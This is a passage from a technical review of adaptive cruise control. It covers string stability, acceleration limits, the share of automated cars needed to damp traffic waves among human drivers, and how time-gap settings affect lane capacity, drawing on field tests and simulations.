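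From studies like these, Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the ACC systems "currently implemented" in commercial vehicles are not string stable. But every road test of production ACC in their review dates from 2021 or earlier, and the two largest used cars of model years 2016 to 2019. ACC was far less common in new cars then, so a large share of the ACC cars now on the road must be newer than any of those tested. Manufacturers may since have improved their controllers or shortened the gaps.

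In the most recent test campaign, described in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 km around Germany in November 2023. They found a different fault in one car, which could not hold a steady speed behind a leader that was itself on cruise control. Its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 m/s either side of the leader's, once every 27 seconds, in all 40 stretches they analysed and regardless of the cars' speed.

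Oscillation behind a steady leader is a more basic failure than string instability, since even a string-unstable platoon should settle in that case. Donà and colleagues describe the oscillation but don't trace its cause. In their fuel model, smoothing it out reduced the car's own fuel use by only about 1%.

Cars further back could be affected more, since a 27-second oscillation is slow enough for string-unstable cars to amplify. When the oscillating car drove in the middle of the group, the car behind it amplified the swings. To test longer lines, the team simulated platoons of 5 and 20 cars, drawing gains, time gaps and delays at random from ranges measured on real ACC cars. A car with mid-range values narrowly fails the linear condition even if its delay is ignored. The lead car followed mild speed changes recorded on German motorways, with or without the added oscillation.

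| Change caused by the oscillation | 5 cars | 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root-mean-square) acceleration | +50% | +111% |
| Slowdown of the last car relative to the leader's | +3% | +19% |
| Flow | −0.03% | −1.5% |

The simulation by Donà and colleagues does not support their claim that the effect on the transport network could be "dramatically detrimental". It contains a single line of ACC cars with no junctions, lane changes or human drivers, and even in the longer line the flow fell by only 1.5%. The ride did get much rougher, which matters for comfort and energy use. Donà and colleagues also acknowledge that real controllers may ignore small changes in the leader's speed, in which case the simulation would overstate the effect.

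### When the car reaches its limits

Even a car that passes the linear test can amplify a disturbance if it cannot accelerate or brake as hard as the control law commands. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They estimate from the data that the maximum ACC acceleration falls as speed rises, to about 0.6 m/s² at 25 m/s, which is less than many human drivers use.

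In this example, the car from the previous section that narrowly passed the condition, with K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.6 and a time gap of 1.3 seconds, can accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². Its leader accelerates from 20 to 28 m/s in four seconds.

1. The follower hits its cap almost at once and needs nearly 14 seconds to reach 28 m/s.
2. By then the distance has grown by about 40 metres, although the higher speed calls for only 10 metres more.
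3. The follower is now 29 metres too far back. Matching the leader's speed would leave it there, so it keeps accelerating.
4. It peaks at about 32 m/s before it has recovered enough distance to slow down.

The leader's speed rose by 8 m/s and the follower's by 12 m/s, so the next car back had to respond to a larger speed change than the original one. Without the cap, the follower would have overshot by less than 2%.

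Braking works the same way in reverse. A follower that cannot brake hard enough ends up too close, and must then drive more slowly than its leader to restore the distance. The overshoot is largest when the leader changes speed and holds the new speed. If the leader soon returns to its old speed, the distance is partly restored, although Zhou and colleagues still found a clear overshoot at the end of each wave.

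In tests with real cars, a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius followed a human driver who slowed down, held the lower speed and then accelerated harder than the ACC cars did. All three overshot. This fits the explanation but does not show that an acceleration cap caused the overshoot, because the manufacturers' controllers may be string unstable anyway, and an unstable controller would overshoot even without a cap. The simulations are better evidence because their control law is known to pass the linear test.

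Unlike the law used so far, that law bases the desired distance on the leader's speed instead of the car's own. It has one gain, k, and is string stable when k is below 2/τ. A weaker reaction therefore favours stability, but avoiding a collision requires a stronger one. In a simulation in which the leader suddenly braked from 25 m/s to half that speed, the openpilot follower almost hit it.

The braking limit is partly a choice by the manufacturer, probably for comfort. Zhou and colleagues tried two limits on a real car running a modified openpilot as it approached vehicles stopped at a red light. The car stopped in time with the looser limit, but with the tighter one the driver had to take over at 10 m/s. They also recorded a motorway incident in which a wave of congestion forced a human driver to brake at about 5 m/s², almost twice the hardest braking in their ACC data.

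Davis (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles with limits on acceleration*, proved that acceleration limits never constrain the cars if K2 equals 1/τ, the platoon starts at its desired spacing and the leader stays within the same limits as its followers. Each car's acceleration is then a weighted average of the recent accelerations of the car ahead, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If K1 is also greater than 1/τ², the cars do not collide.

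The proof is sound, but it gives little reassurance about existing cars. It requires K2τ to equal 1, but even the highest K2 and longest time gap in the ranges that Gunter and colleagues fitted give only 0.64. Davis also assumes that the leader accelerates no harder than an ACC car can. In mixed traffic, the leader is often a hurried human driver who may exceed that limit.

### Failing the condition and harming traffic

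An ACC car that amplifies disturbances could still be an improvement if the driver it replaces would have amplified them more. Gunter and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the comparison with human drivers to later work.

In the Hungarian tests, the team also had people drive the same cars on the hilly course without ACC, and calculated how much more energy the followers needed at the wheels than the leader did, a rough measure of unnecessary braking and accelerating. Depending on the speed, the followers needed 11 to 17% more with human drivers, 24 to 29% more with ACC at the shortest gap setting, and 2 to 22% more with ACC at the longest. So ACC did worse than people at short gaps and about as well at long ones. However, the people may have driven unusually well, because they knew they were in a test, had been told to be neither aggressive nor passive, and heard radio warnings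 about hazards ahead.

Safety followed a similar pattern. At the shortest setting on the hilly course, there were moments when some of the rear cars would have hit the car ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither had changed speed. There were no crashes, but drivers or automatic emergency braking intervened several times. Ciuffo and colleagues, who were in the cars, were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead car had braked harder.

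Most of the tested cars fail the condition, and the tests used lines made up only of ACC cars. The results give good reason to expect rougher waves where several such cars follow one another at short gaps. Because hardly any of the tested cars were string-stable, the results cannot show whether string-stable cars would relieve congestion, as advocates of better controllers hope, or whether they can cause breakdowns at on-ramps, as Kerner claims. Settling either question requires experiments or simulations with string-stable cars.

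### Standards and proposed requirements

The ISO standard for ACC provides for time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. At the shortest gap, no choice of gains makes a platoon string stable if the cars have the lags that Zhou and Peng report and their controllers use no acceleration feedback.

When Ciuffo and colleagues reviewed government rules in 2021, carmakers had no legal requirements to meet before selling ACC, because regulators treated it as a comfort feature for which the driver is responsible. The first United Nations regulation on automated vehicles, adopted in 2020, covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h without the driver's intervention. It set a minimum time gap for each speed but contained no requirement or test for string stability. The minimum gaps were close to those the team had measured in its ten cars,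 so complying with them would not guarantee stability.

A UN working group had by then listed not disrupting the normal flow of traffic among its principles for future automated vehicles, but had not yet turned this principle into anything an inspector could check. In early 2024, another UN group was drafting a regulation on driver assistance, and Donà and colleagues cited their oscillating car as an argument for the regulation.

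Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require both ACC and more automated systems to be string stable. They would leave the method to manufacturers but suggest three: a longer minimum time gap, which would reduce road capacity; a faster response (they measured typical delays of 1 to 1.5 seconds); or a controller that reacts to several cars ahead, as attentive drivers do in dense traffic.

They concede that compliance would be hard to verify in all driving conditions. A regulator would have to decide how large the test disturbance should be, and whether each car must damp it or only the line as a whole. The choice of track could matter just as much. In their data, a platoon of the same ten models, each at its longest gap setting, would usually have passed on the flat circle and failed on the hilly course.

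## String-stable cars among human drivers

If every automated car on a road is string-stable and the other cars have human drivers, a slow speed oscillation shrinks each time it passes through an automated car but may grow each time it passes through a human-driven one. Whether it dies out depends on how much each type of car changes its size and how many cars of each type there are.

### The break-even share

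For small changes around a steady speed, common models of human driving reduce to a transfer function of the same form as the linear ACC law. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) use that form for both human-driven and automated cars in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*. The head-to-tail gain of a mixed line is therefore the product of the followers' gains at each frequency, as in a line of ACC cars.

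Take an oscillation that each human driver amplifies by a factor of 1.05 and each ACC car damps to 0.90. One ACC car offsets two drivers, since 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.90 is 0.99, but it cannot offset three, which would give 1.04. The break-even share therefore lies between a quarter and a third. To find it exactly, let p be the penetration rate. The average gain per car is 0.90 to the power p times 1.05 to the power (1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the requirement that this be at most 1 into

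p ln 0.90 + (1 − p) ln 1.05 ≤ 0

p ≥ ln 1.05 / (ln 1.05 − ln 0.90) = 0.0488 / 0.1542 ≈ 0.32

At least 32% of the cars must use ACC. Bahavarnia and Taha derive the same kind of condition for drivers who differ from one another by averaging the logarithms of the drivers' gains.

| Share of ACC cars | Speed swing of the 100th follower, as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 0% | 131 |
| 10% | 28 |
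| 20% | 6.0 |
| 30% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.28 |

Real cars would stop long before a swing grew 131-fold, so the top rows of the table represent a jam. Even below break-even, a share of ACC cars slows the growth of the oscillation. It grows tenfold over about 47 cars without ACC, and over about 128 cars at a share of 20%. In a short queue, that could keep a small oscillation from bringing traffic to a stop.

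### Slow oscillations set the requirement

The 32% applies to one frequency. A mixed line is string stable only if the ACC cars offset the human drivers at every frequency, and ACC damping fades as oscillations get slower, since every car's gain approaches 1. For slow oscillations, the gain of a car that obeys the linear law is approximately

|G| ≈ 1 − cω², with c = (K1τ² + 2K2τ − 2) / (2K1)

The expression in the first bracket is the margin by which the car meets the string-stability condition. The damping is proportional to ω², so an oscillation with twice the period gets a quarter of the damping.

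Human amplification fades at the same rate, so the break-even share approaches a fixed value as oscillations get slower. If the drivers' gain is about 1 + hω², that value is h/(h + c). An ACC car that only just passes the test has a c close to zero, so the break-even share is close to 100%.

The table below shows how much the margin matters. The human driver is the standard one in Bahavarnia and Taha's simulations. The first ACC car is the one that narrowly passed in the earlier ten-car example, with K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.6 and a time gap of 1.3 seconds. The second has K1 = K2 = 0.8 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the settings Bahavarnia and Taha's method selects from the range they allow.

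| Period of the oscillation | Human gain | Gain of the narrowly stable car | Share needed | Gain of the strongly stable car | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 1.024 | 0.864 | 14% | 0.793 | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 1.010 | 0.987 | 42% | 0.946 | 15% |
| 1 minute | 1.003 | 0.998 | 60% | 0.985 | 15% |
| Very slow | near 1 | near 1 | 69% | near 1 | 15% |

Both cars are string stable, but among the same drivers, one must make up 69% of the traffic and the other 15%. Passing the platoon test is therefore a poor guide to how much a car can help the drivers around it.

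Very slow oscillations may not matter much, because they grow so little per car. A one-minute oscillation would have to pass about 260 of these drivers to double. However, the 15% figure is optimistic, because Bahavarnia and Taha leave out actuator lag and sensor delay, and their K1 of 0.8 is more than twelve times the highest value that Gunter and colleagues fitted to a production car.

### What the order of the cars changes

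Numbers multiply to the same result in any order, so in the linear model the last car's speed swing does not depend on where the ACC cars are. The cars in between can have very different rides. Take 100 followers, 32 of them with ACC, and the gains of 1.05 and 0.90 again:

- If all 68 human drivers come first, the swing grows 28-fold before it reaches the first ACC car.
- If an ACC car follows every second driver, and the few drivers left over are at the back, the swing never exceeds 1.10 times the leader's.
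- If all the ACC cars come first, the swing shrinks to 3% of its original size and then grows back.

In all three arrangements, the last car's swing is 95% of the leader's. On a road, however, the first would fail, because a 1 m/s swing by the leader would grow to 28 m/s partway down the line and bring cars to a stop. The third would not damp a disturbance that starts behind the ACC cars, such as one caused by a lane change, because only human drivers follow. Spreading the ACC cars out is the safest choice, and Bahavarnia and Taha do so in their simulations, although the order makes no difference to their stability calculation.

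The order of the cars affects errors in distance. In *Infrastructure assisted adaptive driving to stabilise heterogeneous vehicle strings*, Wang (2018) studied a scheme in which a roadside system detects an approaching disturbance and signals one connected car to lengthen its time gap. In the main simulation, five ACC cars with a time gap of 1.2 seconds follow a leader, and the line is string unstable. If the last car lengthens its gap to 3 seconds, distance errors no longer grow from the first follower to the last. If the third car lengthens its gap instead, it needs 4.8 seconds, or 144 metres at 30 m/s.

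The last car has an easier task because Wang measured distance error, which depends on the car's own settings as well as on its speed swing. With these gains, a 3-second time gap roughly halves the distance error for a given speed swing, but it does not reduce the swing itself in the same way. With the delays left out, the product rule gives the last car a speed swing about 5% larger than the leader's for a 30-second oscillation, even with the 3-second gap. A human driver behind that car would have to deal with the speed swing and would not benefit from the car's smaller distance error.

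In simulations, Wang's scheme still suppressed the disturbance when the roadside system's estimates of the cars' gains were wrong by 10% and the true actuator lag was up to three times the assumed one. The car had to change its time gap gradually, over 15 seconds, because an abrupt change could start a second disturbance. All the followers were ACC cars, so the tests do not cover human drivers, who are less predictable and for whom Wang also intends the method.

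### Drivers who differ from one another

Most calculations of this kind model every driver as a copy of one typical driver. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) cites 2021 work by Montanino and colleagues, which found that treating a varied stream of cars as identical can overestimate its string instability.

One likely reason is that drivers do not all amplify the same oscillations. Suppose two cars both have K2 = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.1 seconds, but one has K1 = 0.5 and the other K1 = 0.1. The first amplifies oscillations with a period of 13 seconds most, and the second those with a period of 25 seconds. Together they enlarge no oscillation by more than a factor of about 1.38. Two identical cars with the average K1 of 0.3 amplify the same oscillation most, and together they enlarge it by a factor of 1.50.

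Assuming identical drivers can also underestimate the share of automated cars needed. When Bahavarnia and Taha randomly varied the coefficients of 24 simulated drivers by up to 15%, the share needed under the head-to-tail test rose from 15.4% to 18.1%. This was a single random draw, which may have contained more unstable drivers than average, but it shows that the identical-driver result is not a safe upper limit.

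### Large disturbances and connected cars

Even a mix that passes the linear test at every frequency may jam after hard enough braking. In *Destroying Phantom Jams with Connectivity and Automation*, Molnar and Orosz (2024) simulated a line of 49 identical human drivers with a reaction time and limits on acceleration and braking. The disturbance died out when the leader briefly slowed by 15 m/s, but a slowdown of 16 m/s left the same drivers in stop-and-go traffic. They call this bistability. It resembles the metastable flow in Kerner's theory, although it arises here on a road without a bottleneck.

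They then added automated cars and charted the controller gains that keep traffic smooth. With one automated car in three, some gains that passed the linear test still allowed a jam after a large disturbance, but a designer could avoid them. With one in two, such gains were a smaller share of those that passed the test.

The cars in those charts were connected. Each received the speed of the next automated car ahead, several human drivers further on, so it could start to slow before the disturbance had passed through those drivers. The simple product rule does not apply to such a car, because part of its response bypasses the drivers in between. Molnar and Orosz deliberately chose very unstable drivers, with a reaction time of one second. Among them, connected cars smoothed the traffic when they made up one car in six (17%), but not one in seven. Automated cars with no connection (ACC cars)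 had to make up as much as 50% of the traffic, even with the best gains from earlier road experiments.

Radio links reach only a few hundred metres, so when very few cars are connected, they may be too far apart to communicate. Molnar and Orosz simulated a single lane, where cars cannot change lanes to fill a gap.

Estimates of the share needed to stabilise traffic vary widely. In *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, Stern, Gunter and Work mention simulations by Davis in which ACC stabilised traffic at a share of 20%. Molnar and Orosz's figure is 50%, and Bahavarnia and Taha's is 15%. These figures are compatible because each depends on how unstable the simulated drivers are and how strong a controller the researchers allow, so none applies to ACC in general.

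### One controlled car on a ring

The best-known experiment on mixed traffic needed far fewer automated cars than any of these figures. Earlier researchers had shown that people driving round a circular track, evenly spaced and at the same speed, soon produce stop-and-go waves even without a bottleneck. Stern and others repeated the set-up in work published in 2018, with a computer controlling one car and people driving the rest. In a later summary, Stern and colleagues reported that one controlled car among 21 was enough to damp the waves. Compared with the same traffic with stop-and-go waves, fuel consumption fell by 39%, emissions fell by up to 74% and throughput rose by up to 14%.

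By the product rule, if the other 20 drivers each amplified an oscillation by a factor of 1.05, together they would enlarge it 2.65 times. To cancel that growth, the controlled car would have to cut the oscillation to 38% of its size. An ACC car that damps to 0.90 would reduce it by only 10%.

The car in the experiment ran a controller designed to damp waves, so its success is weak evidence about commercial ACC systems. Stern, Gunter and Work also tested a commercial system, in a 2015 electric sedan, and the best-fitting model was string unstable at both the shortest and longest following settings. At the longest setting, a string-stable model fitted only 7% worse, so the evidence of instability there is weaker.

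On a ring, the number of cars and the length of road are fixed, so smoother driving raises the average speed and hence the flow. The 14% gain in throughput therefore measures how much the waves had reduced the flow of those 21 cars, and does not show that an automated car raises the capacity of a bottleneck.

### Why a ring is easier than a road

On a ring, the controlled car can damp the same wave on every lap. On an open road, the wave passes each car only once, then continues upstream through human drivers who may rebuild it. The controlled car may also need a large gap to absorb the wave, and on a motorway other drivers can cut into that gap.

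A disturbance on a ring must also match itself after one lap, so the cars can sustain only certain oscillations. Bahavarnia and Taha find these by setting the product of all the transfer functions equal to 1, and then check whether any of them grows. Requiring that none grows is weaker than requiring a head-to-tail gain of at most 1 at every frequency. The two requirements become equivalent only as the number of cars becomes very large.

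Automated cars look more effective on smaller rings. For 24 identical human drivers on a ring, four automated cars are enough according to Bahavarnia and Taha's method, while the head-to-tail test requires five. For 12 slightly different drivers on a smaller ring, one automated car is enough according to their method, while the head-to-tail test requires three.

Simulations suggest the same. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cummins and colleagues, who simulated cars running a wave-damping controller called FollowerStopper and found that it could perform differently on a ring and on a straight road.

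The ring with 12 drivers also shows the price of using as few automated cars as possible. Bahavarnia and Taha compared one automated car with three, each with suitable gains, after a small disturbance to one of the human-driven cars:

| | One automated car | Three automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration rate | 7.7% | 20% |
| Deviation from steady positions | 0.0817 | 0.0640 |
| Smallest modelling error that could make the traffic unstable | 0.0014 | 0.0186 |

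With a single car, the deviations were 28% larger, which is tolerable. The 92% fall in the real stability radius, shown in the last row, is more worrying. This radius is the size of the smallest change to the equations' coefficients that would make the traffic unstable. It allows for changes of any kind, including some that could not occur on a road, so it may overstate the danger. But human drivers vary from day to day by much more than a fraction of a percent, so a design with so little margin would be hard to rely on outside a simulation.

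Researchers have since moved from test tracks to real traffic. Bahavarnia and Taha refer to a field test by the CIRCLES consortium with 100 automated vehicles, which its organisers describe as the largest mobile traffic-control experiment to date. That fleet is still small compared with the traffic on a busy motorway. If four lanes each carried 2,000 cars an hour and the fleet were spread over an hour, it would make up about one car in 80. If each human driver amplified a wave by a factor of 1.05, each automated car would have to cut it to about 2% of its size to cancel the growth. Without advance warning of slow traffic ahead, cars this sparse could at best weaken waves for the drivers close behind them.

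### Automated cars in recorded traffic

Most of the work so far begins with a controller designed to be stable, but Lyu and colleagues started from recordings of cars on real roads. They cut the recordings into about 10.6 million four-second clips, each showing one car following another. The automated cars had not been selected for string stability. They came from several public collections, including one of commercial ACC systems and one from the self-driving company Waymo.

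Lyu and colleagues fitted the intelligent driver model, a widely used formula for how a car accelerates in response to the one ahead, to each clip. They treated the four pairings of human and automated follower and leader separately, and trained a neural network to generate realistic model settings for each pairing at a given speed. They then assembled random lines of 100 cars, varying the share of automated cars and the clustering (how often cars of the same kind followed one another), and calculated the head-to-tail gain.

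| Speed | Followers that amplify some oscillation | Peak head-to-tail gain in the worst mixes | Periods that the line typically amplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 57–67% | about 3.5 | about 1 minute or longer |
| 20 m/s | 27–53% | about 1.4 | about 10 minutes or longer |
| 30 m/s | 14–24% | below 1.05 | about 26 minutes or longer |

The percentages are ranges across the four pairings, and the peak gains are levels that only one random line in 20 exceeded. At 20 and 30 m/s, automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify, while at 10 m/s both kinds often did. Individual cars usually amplified little, with nine in ten followers having a peak gain below about 1.07 even at 10 m/s, so the large gains came from many small ones multiplied together.

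The worst cases combined a high share of automated cars with strong clustering. Automated cars tend to amplify similar slow oscillations, so their effects reinforce one another when several drive in a row, while a mix of pairings partly reduces this reinforcement. The rule that order leaves the last car's swing unchanged does not apply here, because it assumes that each car behaves the same whichever car it follows. In these data, an automated car behaves differently behind another automated car than behind a human driver, so clustering changes the gains.

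Part of the clustering effect may also be statistical. Lyu and colleagues fixed the average share of automated cars but let the number in each line vary. That number varies more when the cars are clustered, which alone would raise the results for the worst one in 20 lines.

Simulations with the full nonlinear model supported the pattern at low speed. When the leader's speed swung by 5% around 10 m/s, the swing had grown by the last car in all three mixes that Lyu and colleagues tried. At 20 m/s it shrank in all three, though much less in the mix with many clustered automated cars, and at 30 m/s it also shrank. So in these data the problem occurs mostly in slow, dense traffic. An oscillation that takes 26 minutes and grows by less than 5% over 100 cars matters little in practice.

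The clips are a weak basis for conclusions about slow oscillations. Lyu and colleagues fitted each car's settings to four seconds of driving and used them to predict its response to changes that last a minute or more. The prediction is only reliable if the intelligent driver model correctly describes behaviour that the clips are too short to show. A check on 40-second recordings found small speed errors, below 0.5 m/s, but it covered only one example of each pairing. The comparison between human and automated cars is also uncertain because the recordings come from different places. Many of the high-speed automated cars were on highways, for instance, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the car from that of the road.

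Even so, their practical advice is sound. They want string-stability tests to include slow, repeated speed changes and long lines of cars. They also warn against assuming that a dedicated lane for automated cars would smooth traffic. Such a lane puts the cars one behind another, which increases the damping if they are string stable at that lane's speeds but strengthens the waves if they are not.

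## Time gaps and road capacity

With a long enough time gap, a platoon can damp every disturbance and still carry less traffic than human drivers do.

### The flow limit

The earlier formula for the flow of identical ACC cars is easier to extend to mixed traffic when written in terms of headway, the time between the fronts of successive cars. In steady traffic the headway is the time gap τ plus the time a car takes to cover its own length d at speed v, so a lane can carry at most

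q = 3600/(τ + d/v)

cars per hour. Kerner (2016), in *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, sets d at 7.5 metres and v at 30 m/s. That is long for a car, but reasonable if it includes the standstill distance, which the earlier formula listed separately.

The table uses Kerner's values for d and v. The last column shows the K2 that the string-stability condition requires when K1 is 0.3.

| Time gap | Flow limit, cars per hour per lane | K2 required |
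|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 2,667 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 s | 2,323 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 s | 2,057 | 0.44 |
| 2.0 s | 1,600 | 0.20 |

Lengthening the time gap from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds cuts the required K2 by almost three-quarters and the flow limit by 40%. The flow limit does not depend on the gains, because they have no effect once every car is at its desired distance and speed. In undisturbed traffic, the failing platoon from the ten-car example could carry 2,667 cars per hour, while the passing one, with its 2.0-second gap, could carry at most 1,600.

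Driving faster recovers little of the loss. At a 2.0-second gap, increasing the speed from 30 to 40 m/s raises the limit only to 1,646, and it can't reach 1,800 at any speed. Slowing to 10 m/s has a larger effect, reducing the limit to 1,309. Kerner notes that if more cars arrive than the lane can carry, congestion forms even when every car has ACC and the platoon is string stable. He therefore keeps demand well below the limit in his simulations of mixed flow, so that any breakdown must have another cause.

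Without acceleration feedback, a string-stable platoon needs a time gap of at least twice the actuator lag, which limits its flow. At 30 m/s, the maximum flow is 2,880 cars per hour with a lag of 0.5 seconds and 1,600 with a lag of 1.0 second.

The production cars that Gunter and colleagues tested would need even longer time gaps to be string stable. A hypothetical car with the highest K1 and the highest K2 in their fits (0.064 and 0.293) would need a gap of 2.65 seconds to meet the stability condition, even with no sensor delay, which would limit flow to about 1,240 cars per hour.

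### Mixed flow

When ACC cars share a lane with human drivers, the headways of all the cars that pass in an hour still add up to 3,600 seconds. The flow limit therefore depends on the average headway. If p is the penetration rate, h_A the headway of an ACC car and h_H that of a human driver, then

q = 3600/(p·h_A + (1 − p)·h_H)

Suppose human drivers keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, so that their headway at 30 m/s is 1.75 seconds and a lane of them carries 2,057 cars per hour. That is close to the human average of about 2,050 implied by the comparisons in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2021). With ACC cars at 1.1 seconds, automation raises capacity. With ACC cars at 2.0 seconds, it lowers capacity by a similar amount at first:

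| Share of ACC cars | Flow limit, ACC at 1.1 s | Flow limit, ACC at 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,057 | 2,057 |
| 10% | 2,105 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 2,209 | 1,895 |
| 50% | 2,323 | 1,800 |
| 100% | 2,667 | 1,600 |

If 30% of cars use ACC, for example, the average headway with the shorter gap is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.63 seconds, which gives 2,209 cars per hour. In this calculation, an ACC car raises the limit if its time gap is shorter than that of the driver it replaces, whether or not it damps disturbances.

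### When the order of the cars matters

If each type of car keeps the same gap whatever type of car it follows, the order of the cars does not affect the average headway. The order does affect it if automated cars keep one gap behind human drivers and another behind each other.

Lyu and colleagues fitted a car-following model to their recordings of real traffic. In the model, the desired time gap of automated cars averaged 1.99 seconds behind a human driver and 1.43 seconds behind another automated car. These averages pool all speeds and places, so they are a rough guide.

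Take a lane in which half the cars are automated, with gaps rounded to 2.0 and 1.4 seconds, and human drivers who always keep 1.5 seconds. At 30 m/s the flow limit depends on the arrangement:

- If the two types alternate, every automated car follows a human driver. The average headway is 2.0 seconds and the limit is 1,800 cars per hour.
- If the order is random, half of the automated cars follow another automated car. The limit is 1,946.
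- If the automated cars drive in one long block, nearly all of them follow another automated car. The limit is about 2,118.

Without automated cars, the capacity would be 2,057. The same automated cars in the same numbers can therefore lower capacity by 12% or raise it by 3%.

Lyu and colleagues describe arrangements between these extremes with a clustering intensity, O. If p is the penetration rate, the chance that the car behind an automated car is also automated is p + O(1 − p), which equals p when O is zero and approaches 1 as O does. They then weight the average headway of each of the four pairings by how often that pairing occurs.

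Human drivers may also adjust their time gap to the type of car in front. In the same fits, their desired gap averaged 1.35 seconds behind another human driver and 1.01 seconds behind an automated car. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes earlier work that also found shorter headways behind automated cars. That work partly used the same recordings, from the self-driving project Lyft Level 5, so it is not fully independent support. If the effect is real, automated cars could raise capacity a little because human drivers follow them more closely.

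### Measured gaps

Whether production ACC raises or lowers the flow limit depends largely on the time gap the driver chooses with a button on the steering wheel or dashboard. Li and colleagues combined data from several test campaigns to measure how far apart ACC cars of model years 2015 to 2019 drive. They selected stretches of at least ten seconds in which the ACC car and the car ahead held nearly the same steady speed and the distance between them varied by no more than a metre, then fitted a straight line to distance against speed. The slope is the time gap, and the intercept is a fixed distance, which in their data includes a car's length.

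Here are four of the cars. The flow limits follow from the fitted lines at 65 mph (29 m/s):

| Car | Shortest setting | Flow limit | Longest setting | Flow limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 electric sedan | 0.60 s + 11.8 m | 3,590 | 1.84 s + 9.9 m | 1,650 |
| 2018 SUV, first model | 0.61 s + 17.4 m | 2,980 | 2.00 s + 5.4 m | 1,650 |
| 2018 SUV, second model | 1.27 s + 5.0 m | 2,500 | 2.02 s + 9.0 m | 1,550 |
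| 2018 hybrid hatchback | 0.87 s + 14.4 m | 2,640 | 2.25 s + 10.4 m | 1,380 |

These cars are among eight that researchers tested at motorway speeds. All eight have a flow limit above the human average of about 2,050 at their shortest setting and below it at their longest. Switching from the shortest to the longest cuts the limit by almost half on average. The lowest figure Li and colleagues give for any car, 1,323 for a Tesla Model S at its longest setting, is less certain because they got it by extending a line fitted to speeds below 16 m/s up to 29 m/s.

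Changing the setting sometimes changes the fixed distance as well as the time gap. Of the 16 cars compared, 10 kept about the same fixed distance at the longer setting, four had a shorter one and two had a longer one. Li and colleagues found no detectable difference due to a car's position in the platoon or its engine mode in the models for which they could check.

A large fixed distance matters most at low speed. At 65 mph and the shortest settings, the first SUV in the table gives a higher road capacity than the second. At 15 m/s the order reverses, with about 2,030 cars per hour for the first and 2,250 for the second, because the first SUV's fixed distance of 17.4 metres takes almost twice as long to cover as at 65 mph. A capacity figure for motorway speed alone can therefore hide poor performance in slow traffic.

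If the fitted line held all the way to a standstill, the first SUV would take up 17.4 metres of a queue and only 57 such cars would fit on a kilometre of lane. Queues would then reach further back and block more junctions. Lapardhaja, Godier and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *ACC, Queue Storage, and Worrisome News for Cities*. They use field experiments in congested conditions to forecast rush-hour traffic when most drivers rely on ACC.

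The straight-line figure probably exaggerates the problem for at least some cars. Li and colleagues warn that the relation is likely to change at very low speeds. In Goodall and Lan's *Car-following Characteristics of Adaptive Cruise Control from Empirical Data* (2020), a 2017 Audi Q7 typically stopped about 3.5 metres behind the car ahead. Adding 5 metres for the car itself gives 8.5 metres per car, or nearly 120 cars per kilometre.

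### The settings drivers use

The Audi offers five time-gap settings: 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.6 seconds. Goodall and Lan report that the setting returns to 1.8 seconds each time the driver restarts the car. With Kerner's values for length and speed, the flow limit is 2,880 cars per hour at the shortest setting, 1,756 at the default and 935 at the longest. If everyone drove such a car and kept the default, a lane would carry about 15% fewer cars than in the example with human drivers at 1.5 seconds. A manufacturer's choice of default could therefore affect capacity more than the rest of the controller does.

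Studies of ordinary driving suggest that people tend to use long gaps with ACC. In *Driving Characteristics and Adaptive Cruise Control*, a 2017 study by Schakel and others, eight people drove four car models. According to Li and colleagues' summary, distances and headways in nearly saturated traffic were longer with ACC on than with it off, and acceleration varied less. An earlier trial, in which people drove 20 Volkswagen Passats for six months, also found steadier speeds and a longer average headway with ACC. Drivers decide when to switch ACC on, so part of the difference may reflect the traffic in which they chose to use it.

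One early simulation used the time gaps that members of the public chose in a field experiment. It found that ACC was unlikely to change lane capacity much, whatever share of cars used it, but that cooperative cars raised capacity greatly once they made up a moderate to high share of traffic.

In 2021, Shang and Stern studied how commercially available ACC affects highway stability and throughput. Lyu and colleagues group this paper with empirical studies that have reported cautious gaps, delayed responses or string instability. They contrast these studies with more favourable ones, which often assume connected cars, short gaps within platoons or controllers designed for stability. The results therefore differ partly because researchers model different kinds of cars.

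Capacity also depends on more than steady gaps. Yang, Chon-Kan Munoz and colleagues ran field tests with a Toyota Corolla and released the data as MicroSimACC. They conclude that current ACC cars give about the same capacity as human drivers in steady, free-flowing traffic, but can reduce it when queues form and speeds keep changing.

A slow return to speed is one likely reason. The car with capped acceleration in the earlier example was still 29 metres too far back when it reached its leader's speed of 28 m/s. That distance adds about one second to its headway. With a time gap of 1.3 seconds and Kerner's car length, a lane full of cars in that state would carry about 1,380 cars per hour, compared with 2,300 once they had closed the extra distance. Yang and colleagues point out that catching up takes a long time on a real road and that other traffic can easily interrupt it.

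Electric cars may do better because they can accelerate more promptly. Field experiments with electric ACC cars suggest that they could reach 2,931 cars per hour per lane in steady traffic and sustain that flow when speeds fluctuate.

### Lower flow in slow traffic, higher flow in fast traffic

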